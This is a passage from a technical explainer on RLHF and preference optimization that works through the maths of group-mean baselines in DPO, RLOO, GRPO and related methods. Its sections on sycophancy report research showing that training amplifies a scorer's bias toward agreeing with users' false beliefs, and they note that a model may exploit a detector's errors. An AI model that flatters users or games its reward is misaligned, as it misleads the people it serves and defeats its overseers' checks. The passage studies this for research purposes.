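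Deviation weights shift the average of the preferred set back towards its highest-scoring responses. Suppose one preferred response has 400 words and scores 3 points above the mean, and another has 200 words and scores 1 point above. Their plain average length is 300 words. With the exponential weights of 4.48 and 1.65 from the earlier example, the weighted average is 346. With a multiplier of 0.1, close to the mild weighting that seemed to work best, it is 310. Unequal weights also lower the effective sample size, since these two responses reduce sampling error only about as much as 1.65 equally weighted ones would.

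If users have different tastes, DPO's result also depends on which responses are in the dataset, because DPO in effect ranks each response by how often it beats the others. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's preference between two other responses. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not remove this effect, because it is not a sampling error.

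### How a scorer's bias reaches the policy

A different theorem connects the scorer to the trained model directly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study models that agree with a user's false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their result covers any bounded attribute $a$, and it starts from the best policy $\pi^*$ under the KL-penalized objective. In the notation used so far,

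$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[a]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[a]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(a,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\beta}\operatorname{Cov}(a,r)\quad\text{for large }\beta.$$

The covariance over the reference model's responses to one prompt is positive if responses with more of the attribute tend to score higher, and training then increases the attribute. The approximation holds when the penalty is strong and the policy changes only a little.

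The covariance of an attribute with the score is the average of the attribute times the score's deviation. In the earlier example of a scorer that favors length, four responses of 100, 100, 200 and 800 words had deviations of +1, −1, −2 and +2. The products average +300, so training on these scores makes answers longer. With the fair deviations of +3, +1, −1 and −3, the products average −550, so training makes answers shorter. More responses would give a more precise estimate of the scorer's covariance but would not correct the scorer's bias.

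Shapira and colleagues trace the covariance back to the raters. Their analysis assumes unlimited comparison data, which removes sampling error. Even then, a reward model that fits the raters' preferences exactly favours agreement if the raters do. It isn't enough for raters to prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons, because under the Bradley–Terry model a few comparisons that agreeing answers lose heavily can outweigh many that they win narrowly.

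They also give an exact formula for best-of-$N$ selection, in which the model writes $N$ responses and a scorer picks the best:

$$\text{change in the average of } a \;=\; N\operatorname{Cov}\big(a,\,U^{N-1}\big),$$

where $U$ is the fraction of the reference model's responses that score no higher than the given one. Suppose half of all responses agree with the user's mistake, and that this proportion rises steadily from 35% among the lowest scores to 65% among the highest. The best of four responses then agrees 59% of the time, and the best of sixteen 63% of the time. Many training recipes choose their preferred response in exactly this way.

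### Measured biases of reward models

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's wrong belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, scored them with public reward models and centred the scores within each prompt. The agreeing responses still had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

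Newer reward models are still biased toward agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested current models only on questions where they scored the correct option highest when the user suggested nothing, so its results exclude errors the models would have made without a suggestion. The paper lists this bias among those that remain unsolved.

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), studies since the first uses of RLHF on language models have found that reward models' scores correlate with length independently of content, and training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. Correcting for length alone can push training towards other features that the reward model scores highly, most probably agreement with the user and a confident tone. Two methods that weakened the link between reward and length also made reward models less accurate overall, and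 more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

Adding raters may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share the same bias. Their agreement then looks like a sign of quality, and checks that discard disputed ratings won't find the bias.

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose changes the scores and leaves the number of responses alone. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from every response that agrees with a false belief, with

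$$\lambda=\max\!\Big(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting responses. They prove that this keeps the policy as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce, while making it no more sycophantic than the reference model. They did not train a model with it. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

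### Experiments that vary the number of responses

Testing the theorem directly would require training several models that differ only in the number of responses per prompt and measuring an attribute of their answers, such as length or format. The SWEPO and MPO papers contain no such test. Gupta and colleagues report win rates for different numbers of responses, but win rates can rise for many reasons besides reduced bias. In their REFA experiments, they measured answer length but varied the strength of the length penalty, not the number of responses.

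Published win rates give indirect evidence about length bias, since a model whose raw win rate is above its length-controlled one probably gained from giving long answers. Gupta and colleagues report on-policy experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in which DPO's raw rate was 3.3 points below its length-controlled rate, while MPO's was 1.6 points above. In the REFA paper, they list off-policy results for the base version of Mistral-7B, where the raw rate was 2.6 points below for DPO and 5.4 points below for MPO. Using more responses, as MPO does, thus went with longer answers in one case and probably shorter ones in the other. These comparisons also change the loss, so they can't isolate the effect of the number of responses, but they show no general reduction in length bias.

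*Finding the Sweet Spot* varied the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. As the number increased, win rates fluctuated for the base version of Llama-3-8B and fell for the instruction-tuned version. They also eventually fell for two Mistral models. This study also measured win rates, not bias, so growing scorer bias is only one possible explanation for the declines.

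The closest to a direct test is the best-of-$N$ experiment by Shapira and colleagues, which measured agreement with the user as $N$ grew. They first used responses from a separate model to divide the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreeing or correcting responses. Choosing from more responses strengthened the effect of the reward model's preference, making the chosen answer more sycophantic where it favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. No training took place between the steps, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained on the selected responses would behave. However, a version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model it started from.

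### Where more responses do help

Sampling error can still affect individual prompts when it nearly disappears from the overall average. If the only preferred answer to a medical question is a bulleted list, the training data for that question can't show that a paragraph would have been equally good, but three more good answers probably would. Similar prompts may supply the missing information, so extra responses should help most on prompts that have few similar ones in the dataset. Training on more responses per prompt also makes use of those that developers have already paid to generate and score.

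More responses can reduce estimator bias as well. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, replace each log-ratio in a pairwise loss with the average log-ratio of a whole set of responses. In the squared version, the loss depends on the square of a gap between two averages. Noise in the averages makes this square too large, by an average of

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_l^2}{k},$$

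where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the variances of the log-ratios in the preferred and rejected sets. If both variances are 4, the excess is 8 with one response on each side and 2 with four. Wang and colleagues remove it by subtracting an estimate of the two terms, which requires at least two responses per side. The logistic version has no such simple correction, but in a small simulation of the squared form the uncorrected estimate became nearly as accurate as the corrected one once the samples were large.

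The same work contains the best evidence that using groups can reduce bias in the everyday sense. Language models asked for a random whole number in a given range favour certain numbers. Wang and colleagues built about 3,000 pairs of sets, each pairing a set drawn from a uniform distribution with one that was not, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer the uniform set. They judged the results by entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and found that comparing sets worked better than comparing single responses. The same approach reduced gender and race biases in image models' pictures of people in various occupations.

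These gains came from labels assigned to each set of responses as a whole. If a prompt asks for a random number, 3 is no better than 7, so a fair scorer rating responses individually would give both the same score. A group-mean method would then learn nothing from the prompt, however many responses it had.

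## Group-mean baselines in reinforcement learning with reward models

In reinforcement learning, the group mean serves as a baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from each reward to make the updates less noisy. The rewards may come from a reward model or an automatic checker.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Training tries to raise the average reward of the policy's responses to a prompt. Each update follows the gradient of this average, the direction in which a small change to the parameters $\theta$ raises it fastest. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

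$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it from a sample of them. The gradient $g_i = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction that makes response $i$ more likely. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this kind, moves the parameters along the average of $r_i\,g_i$.

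Raw rewards make this estimate very noisy. Suppose a policy has only two answers, A with a score of 9 and B with a score of 7, and picks A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, which is currently 50%. Then $g$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the true gradient is 0.5. Sampling A gives an update of 4.5, while sampling B gives −3.5, which makes the worse answer more likely. The updates average to 0.5, but each one is far from it. If we subtract the mean score of 8 from both scores, A gives $1\times0.5$ and B gives $(-1)\times(-0.5)$, so every sample gives exactly 0.5.

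Subtracting a number $b$ doesn't change the average update, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The response probabilities always add up to one, so subtracting the same baseline from every response's reward doesn't change the average update. The baseline may be random and depend on the prompt. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the proof requires only that, for a given prompt, $b$ is independent of the response whose reward it adjusts. A baseline equal to the response's own reward violates this condition and makes every update zero.

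A natural choice for $b$ is the policy's expected reward on the prompt, which the methods below estimate without PPO's extra network.

### RLOO

RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each response with the mean of the others:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

The advantage $A_i$ of response $i$ is its score minus a baseline, the mean score of the other responses in the group. The update is the average of $A_i\,g_i$ over the group, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the response's log-probability. For scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, the baselines are 5, 5.67, 6.33 and 7, so the advantages are +4, +1.33, −1.33 and −4. Because the policy draws each response separately, the baseline is independent of response $i$, and the expected update equals the gradient of expected reward. The method dates from 2019, and *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to language models trained on human preferences.

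A plain group mean includes the response's own score and so breaks the independence condition, but the damage is slight. The average of $(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i$ has three parts. The reward $r_i$ contributes the true gradient. The other responses' scores contribute zero, by the proof above. The response's own share of the mean, $r_i/G$, takes away $1/G$ of the true gradient. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i\big]=\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r].$$

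The expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to three quarters of its size with four responses, or to half with two. A higher learning rate makes up for this. But a KL penalty added to the loss as a separate term doesn't shrink, so with four responses its weight relative to the reward is 4/3 of what it would be under RLOO with the same $\beta$.

The group also gives only a rough estimate of the expected reward, which adds some noise. Let $\mu$ be the true expected reward on the prompt. RLOO's update then splits into

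$$\frac1G\sum_i(r_i-\mu)\,g_i\;-\;\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(r_j-\mu)\,g_i .$$

The left-hand sum is the update that a perfect baseline would give. The right-hand sum has mean zero, and its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/(G(G-1))$, while that of the left-hand sum shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. Zhou and colleagues conclude that with large groups the method does as well as one that knows the true expected reward.

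Larger groups aren't always better, though, because a fixed budget of $N$ responses then covers fewer prompts. With $N/G$ prompts, the variance of the whole update has the form

$$\frac1N\Big(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}\Big),$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, $c_2$ the noise that a perfect baseline would leave, and $c_3$ the noise from estimating the baseline. It is smallest at $G=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, which is 8 if $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$. The budget $N$ drops out, so the best group size stays the same when developers can afford more responses. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this relationship the GRPO scaling law. In practice, the constants depend on the data and the model, and developers would have to estimate them.

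### GRPO and the standard deviation

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) in 2024 to train models on mathematics, and later used it for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO subtracts the mean of all the responses and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_j(r_j-\bar r)^2}.$$

For scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, $s=\sqrt5=2.24$, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (Some software divides by $G-1$ inside the square root, which makes them slightly smaller.)

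The full objective for a group is

$$\frac1G\sum_i\Big[\min\big(w_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(w_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big],\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the responses. Developers often make several updates from one batch, and $w_i$ measures how much a response's probability has changed since the batch was generated. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a good response's probability above $1+\epsilon$ times its old value, or to lower a bad response's probability below $1-\epsilon$ times its old value. $D_i$ is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. At the first update, $w_i$ is 1 and the reward part has the same gradient as the average of $A_i\,g_i$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that RLOO and GRPO differ in practice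 mainly in the clipping and in where the KL penalty goes, since RLOO usually subtracts it from the reward.

Dividing by $s$ changes how much each prompt counts, but not the order or ratios of the advantages within a group. Scores of 2.3, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.7 have deviations a tenth the size of those in the running example, but GRPO gives both groups the same four advantages. In such a near-tie, the division also amplifies any scoring noise.

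With right-or-wrong rewards, the effect has a simple formula. Let $\hat p$ be the share of right answers in a group, and let $\bar g^+$ and $\bar g^-$ be the average directions for its right and wrong answers. Then

$$\text{without division: }\ \hat p(1-\hat p)\,(\bar g^+-\bar g^-),\qquad\text{with division: }\ \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\,(\bar g^+-\bar g^-).$$

The standard deviation of such a group is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, so *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* can describe the choice between these algorithms as a choice of what to do with the standard deviation. Without division by the standard deviation, a group with 10% right answers has a weight of 0.09 and an evenly split group has a weight of 0.25. Division changes these weights to 0.3 and 0.5, which raises the first group's influence from 36% to 60% of the second's.

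Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training maximizes. According to Zhou and colleagues, Davis and Recht proved in 2025 that GRPO maximizes an arcsine transformation of the success rate $p$. For large groups, this follows because the expected update is $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Raising the success rate from 0% to 10% on problems the model never solved adds 0.64 to this objective, about three times the 0.20 added by going from 50% to 60% on problems of medium difficulty. Plain expected reward would weight the two gains equally, and whether GRPO's weighting is a fault depends on what the developers want.

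### Dr. GRPO and the length term

GRPO as first published also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Every token in a response has the same advantage, because the reward arrives only at the end, and Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, count this as the method's main weakness: a decisive step and a filler phrase get equal credit. The length term adds a further distortion. Suppose the responses scored 9, 7, 5 and 3 have 100, 100, 200 and 800 tokens. The push on each token is then proportional to

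$$+0.0134,\quad +0.0045,\quad -0.0022,\quad -0.0017.$$

The worst response gets a smaller update per token than the second-worst only because it is longer. Training can therefore drift towards long bad answers.

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, drops both the length term and the division by $s$. Its advantages are the plain deviations, +3, +1, −1 and −3, and each token gets the full advantage of its response. This matches the policy gradient, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. According to *OR ELSE* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026), the corrected objective uses tokens more efficiently. Apart from clipping, Dr. GRPO is RLOO with every advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$.

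### REINFORCE++ and the whole batch

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, keep a division but compute the standard deviation over the whole batch, which typically holds a thousand or more responses to many prompts. Their method has two versions. The basic one works with a single response per prompt and uses no group mean:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(r)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(r)}.$$

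(It also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward first.) The version "with baseline" subtracts the group mean and then normalizes the deviations across the batch:

$$A_i=\frac{d_i-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(d)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(d)},\qquad d_i=r_i-\bar r.$$

To see the difference, take a tiny batch that contains the running example and the near-tie from a harder prompt:

| Score | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | REINFORCE++ with baseline |
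|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +4.00 | +3.00 | +1.34 | +1.96 | +1.89 |
| 7 | +1.33 | +1.00 | +0.45 | +1.17 | +0.63 |
| 5 | −1.33 | −1.00 | −0.45 | +0.39 | −0.63 |
| 3 | −4.00 | −3.00 | −1.34 | −0.39 | −1.89 |
| 2.3 | +0.40 | +0.30 | +1.34 | −0.67 | +0.19 |
| 2.1 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.45 | −0.74 | +0.06 |
| 1.9 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.45 | −0.82 | −0.06 |
| 1.7 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −1.34 | −0.90 | −0.19 |

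The basic version pushes down the probability of every response to the harder prompt, including the best one. This is noise rather than bias, because the mean of a large batch hardly depends on any single response and is therefore a valid baseline. The shared downward push cancels over many samples. The version with a baseline avoids this noise. Within one batch, its advantages equal Dr. GRPO's divided by a single number, so the near-tie keeps its small influence.

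Hu and colleagues argue that GRPO's advantage is biased by proving that, for normally distributed rewards, a response's average advantage doesn't equal its true distance from the expected reward. This test is too strict, since dividing by any constant other than 1 also fails it, and so would their own method. The proof does correctly show that a very high score raises its own group's standard deviation, so GRPO shrinks the advantages of outliers more than those of ordinary responses. When a group's scores are nearly equal, GRPO gives trivial differences advantages of ordinary size. The advantages don't "explode", as Hu and colleagues warn, because a score can't lie more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations from its group mean.

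In their experiment on mathematics with programming tools, the version with a baseline averaged 24.10% over five competition benchmarks, compared with 22.58% for GRPO and 21.85% for PPO. The two group methods also used different formulas for the KL penalty, so the standard deviation may not explain the whole difference. *ScaleRL*, a large study, provides a cleaner comparison. Hu and colleagues report that it found batch normalization "slightly superior" to normalization within each prompt.

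### The policy that GRPO converges to

A policy is stationary when further training would no longer change it on average. For the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty, that policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Vojnovic and Yun worked out the equivalent for GRPO, leaving out clipping. Their result simplifies to

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-\bar A(y)/\beta},$$

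where $\bar A(y)$ is the expected advantage of response $y$ in a group whose other members come from $\pi$ itself. (The original formula also subtracts the average of $\bar A$ over the policy's responses, which is zero because the advantages in every group add to zero.) The policy appears on both sides of the equation, since $\bar A$ depends on what else the policy writes.

The exponential has given way to a fraction because of the penalty term. GRPO's formula is

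$$D_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}-1.$$

The penalty's average equals the usual KL divergence when the policy writes the responses, but its gradient is different. Near a stationary policy, it acts like the KL divergence in the reverse direction, which penalizes the policy for giving low probability to responses that the reference model would write. A response with an expected advantage of $-5\beta$ keeps a sixth of its reference probability. Under the exponential rule, if one response's reward is $5\beta$ lower than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's falls by more than 99%.

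The denominator must stay positive, so every response the policy still produces must have an expected advantage below $\beta$. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default of $\beta=0.04$ in a widely used training library. At that value, no response can have an expected advantage of 0.04 or more over the policy's other responses, which requires nearly all the probability to be on the best ones.

An example with two possible answers shows the effect of the standard deviation. Suppose the reference model gives the better answer 10% of the time and $\beta=0.5$. The stationary policy gives it with these probabilities:

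| Training method | Score gap of 0.1 | Score gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus KL penalty | 12% | over 99.9% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 59% | 59% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 84% | 84% |

Under the usual objective, the policy barely shifts toward an answer that is slightly better and shifts almost entirely to one that is much better, whereas GRPO treats both cases alike. GRPO's penalty also weakens as training succeeds, because dividing by $s$ has the same effect as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta s$, and $s$ falls as the policy settles on one answer. Vojnovic and Yun show that recovering the usual solution requires both dropping the division and correcting the penalty.

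### Groups of two

With groups of two, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1, or 0 for a tie. The expected advantage of a response becomes

$$\bar A(y)=P(y\text{ scores higher than another response})-P(y\text{ scores lower}),$$

where the other response comes from the policy. GRPO then trains the policy to win pairwise comparisons against its own recent version, and the size of a win makes no difference. Vojnovic and Yun point out that Nash learning from human feedback, a method built on comparisons instead of scores, has the same reward term.

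Suppose the policy writes four responses equally often, and they score 9, 7, 5 and 3. In groups of two, their expected advantages are +0.75, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. Responses scored 10, 3, 2 and 1 would get the same values. In this second set, GRPO therefore pushes up the probability of the response scored 3, as DPO does when it trains on all pairs. In very large groups, that response's advantage is (3 − 4)/3.54, or −0.28, so GRPO pushes its probability down. With graded scores, group size can therefore determine whether GRPO makes a response more or less likely.

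Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is essentially a form of DPO whose pairs come from the model's own responses. They rewrite its update for right-or-wrong rewards as a contrast between the average right answer and the average wrong one, and conclude that the group serves to provide this contrast rather than an accurate baseline. To test this, they trained models on reasoning problems with groups of two, which kept 98.1% of the performance of models trained with groups of sixteen while using an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time.

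That result is striking, because the two answers in a pair are often both right or both wrong. With a success rate of 10%, only 18% of pairs contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 81% of groups of sixteen. Wu and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They say that right and wrong answers to the same prompt have correlated gradients because they come from the same model, so subtracting them cancels much of the noise. But the policy draws the two answers independently for a given prompt, so any correlation has to come from differences between prompts. The ordinary theory of baselines already explains why subtraction helps.

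They also describe the group size as affecting only the precision of the estimate. This is true of Dr. GRPO, apart from the constant factor, but not quite true of GRPO, even with right-or-wrong rewards. Every mixed group of two has a standard deviation of ½, so dividing by it doubles all the advantages, and training raises the plain success rate. The arcsine objective, which gives extra weight to hard and easy prompts, emerges only as groups grow.

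A group of two loses more information with a reward model, because the ±1 advantages don't reflect the size of the gap between graded scores. Rane and colleagues used this setting to train a small Llama model on Anthropic's human preference data about assistant responses. Over three runs, GRPO reached an average reward-model score of 0.49 and PPO reached 0.20. The methods also differed in response length and in how they sampled responses, so Rane and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. A more informative difference is that the policy drifted much further under GRPO than under PPO between generating responses and learning from them. GRPO's full-sized advantages for near-ties may be part of the reason, but the experiment didn't test this.

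### Hard prompts and discarded groups

Groups with only right or only wrong answers don't affect the reward part of the update. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, study the groups that remain. For a success rate $p$, the average group mean among mixed groups is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

With $p=0.1$ and groups of eight, the average baseline over mixed groups is $0.1/0.57$, or about 0.18. All eight answers are wrong in 43% of groups, and leaving out these groups, whose mean is 0, raises the average. A mixed group of eight has at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 0.125, and the baseline on this prompt is always too high. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.9, the average is too low, at 0.82. At 0.5 there is no error in the average. Larger groups reduce the problem. For $p=0.1$, the average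 is 0.50 in groups of two, 0.29 in groups of four and 0.12 in groups of sixteen.

Over all groups, the mean stays unbiased, since 57% of 0.176 plus 43% of zero is 0.1. Yang and colleagues state this themselves. What matters for training is whether the update is biased, and the average advantages on this prompt help to answer that:

| | Distance from true success rate | Mixed groups | All groups |
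|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.90 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| Wrong answer | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

Without the division by $s$, the expected update on a hard prompt is no more distorted than on any other. Yang and colleagues stress that right answers to hard prompts get too little credit, and they do get 0.79 instead of 0.90. But 0.79 is 7/8 of 0.90, and the same factor, $(G-1)/G$, applies to every prompt. Wrong answers get too large a penalty in mixed groups and none in the rest, so their average penalty is also 7/8 of the true value.

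Discarding uniform groups doesn't change this by itself, because they would have added zero. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards them and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Each update then contains more mixed groups, which increases every prompt's expected contribution by the same factor, much like a higher learning rate. Resampling the same prompt until it gives a mixed group does change the balance between prompts. The expected contribution of a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 would grow by a factor of 1/0.57, or 1.76, while that of a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 would grow by less than 1%. The error also matters to anyone who uses the retained groups to estimate how hard a prompt is.

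Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to graded scores, where a program might keep only groups in which two scores differ by more than a threshold. This filter removes information, because the deviations in the discarded groups are small but not zero. Without a filter, the issue rarely arises for reward models, because their fine-grained scores seldom tie.

The proposed correction, HA-DW (History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting), keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's success rate across batches. A group counts as hard if its mean $\hat p$ is below $C$ and easy if it is above. HA-DW multiplies the advantages of right answers in hard groups and wrong answers in easy groups by $e^{|\hat p-C|}$, and divides the others by the same number. A constant then scales all the advantages. If $C$ is 0.5 and one answer in a group of eight is right, then before this scaling the right answer's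 advantage rises from +0.875 to +1.27, and those of the seven wrong answers shrink from −0.125 to −0.086.

Lowering the baseline from 0.125 to 0.063 and giving the whole group 36% more weight would produce these same advantages. A group with seven right answers out of eight also gets 36% more weight. Besides correcting the baseline, HA-DW therefore shifts influence from medium prompts to hard and easy ones, as dividing by the standard deviation does.

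Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO, DAPO and a third variant, GSPO, on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points across all nine combinations, and accuracy on two coding benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 3.4 points. With GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model, average mathematics accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.7%, and accuracy on the hardest problems of one benchmark rose by 3.4 points. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave 47.8% to 48.1%, so most of the benefit came from the reweighting rather than from tracking the policy's progress. The consistent gains suggest that the new weights help on such problems. They are weaker evidence that a biased baseline was limiting GRPO's performance, because the weights would change the balance between prompts even if every baseline were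 exact.

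## When scores are noisy or preferences do not fit one scale

Subtracting a group mean from each score assumes that equal gaps between scores mean equal differences in quality, that the scorer's errors are small compared with the spread of scores within a group, and that one number can represent how much people prefer a response.

A reward model trained on comparisons partly meets the assumption about gaps, because the Bradley–Terry model relates each gap in scores to a probability of winning. A judge's marks may not have this property. Suppose a judge marks four responses 8, 6, 5 and 3. The mean is 5.5, so the response marked 6 is above it. A second judge gives the same marks, except that the best response gets 10. The mean is now 6, and MPO would reject the response marked 6, although both judges gave it the same mark.

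### Noise in groups of near-ties

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 7.01, 7.00, 7.00 and 6.99 become advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the scorer is typically off by 0.1, the order of the first and last responses is close to random, yet the policy trains on it as strongly as if the scores were far apart.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, describes the extreme case, in which one of eight responses scores slightly above seven equal ones. That response gets an advantage of +2.47 and the others get −0.35, exactly as if it were right and they were all wrong. The rewards in that paper depend on a limited sample of responders, so who happens to be in the sample can affect which responses get a positive advantage. Right-or-wrong rewards are much safer. In a group of eight with both right and wrong responses, their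 standard deviation is always between 0.354 and 0.535, so dividing by it can change one group's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.51, while graded scores have no such limit.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality $f$ plus an error with variance $\tau^2$. The share of the scores' variance that is noise is then

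$$\frac{\tau^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2}.$$

Suppose the scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise makes up about 4% of the variance in scores if the true qualities are 9, 7, 5 and 3, but about 88% if they are 7.2, 7.1, 6.9 and 6.8. GRPO gives both groups the same total influence because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Without that division, the squared deviations in the second group would typically add up to about 4% of those in the first.

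The division also makes the update less reliable. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the squared error of a prompt's estimated gradient, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. Other things being equal, a group with a tenth of the spread has a lower bound a hundred times as high. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives the usual defense of the division, that it steadies training by shrinking the advantages on prompts whose rewards vary widely and enlarging them on prompts whose rewards are consistent. This is reasonable where a narrow spread means that the scores are dependable, but among near-ties the spread may be narrow only because the responses are alike.

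In experiments where a reward model supplied the scores, results improved without the division by the standard deviation. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.74% with GRPO and 52.57% with only the group mean subtracted. Two versions that also rewarded varied answers gained 5.34 and 3.51 points from the same change. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the change made little difference, as the noise model predicts.

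The damage can be far worse for agents that rarely succeed on long tasks. When every attempt in a group fails, a tiny supplementary reward may be the only difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it to full size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that the standard deviation term alone separated catastrophic training runs from benign ones in this setting.

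Near-ties also become more common as training succeeds. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning, with a language model as judge. As the policy improved, its responses became more alike, and their scores fell within a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. For one prompt, the researchers had the judge score the same responses repeatedly, and the scores varied about as much between repeats as between responses.

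Noise of that size still leaves some signal. If errors and true qualities are normally distributed with equal spread, the better of two random responses gets the higher score 75% of the time. Scoring each response four times and averaging would raise this to 85% if the errors are independent.

### One bad score in a group

A single large error does a different kind of harm, because it changes the baseline for every other response. Suppose a scorer is right about three responses but falls for the fourth, a flattering answer that deserves 2 and gets 10:

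| Fair score | Fair deviation | Score given | Deviation | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1.25 | 6 | −0.75 | −0.39 |
| 6 | +1.25 | 6 | −0.75 | −0.39 |
| 5 | +0.25 | 5 | −1.75 | −0.91 |
| 2 | −2.75 | 10 | +3.25 | +1.69 |

The mean rises from 4.75 to 6.75 and every deviation changes sign. MPO would now treat the worst response as preferred and the other three as rejected. In general, an error of size $e$ shifts each of the other deviations by $e/G$, so the same error in a group of sixteen would shift them by half a point instead of two.

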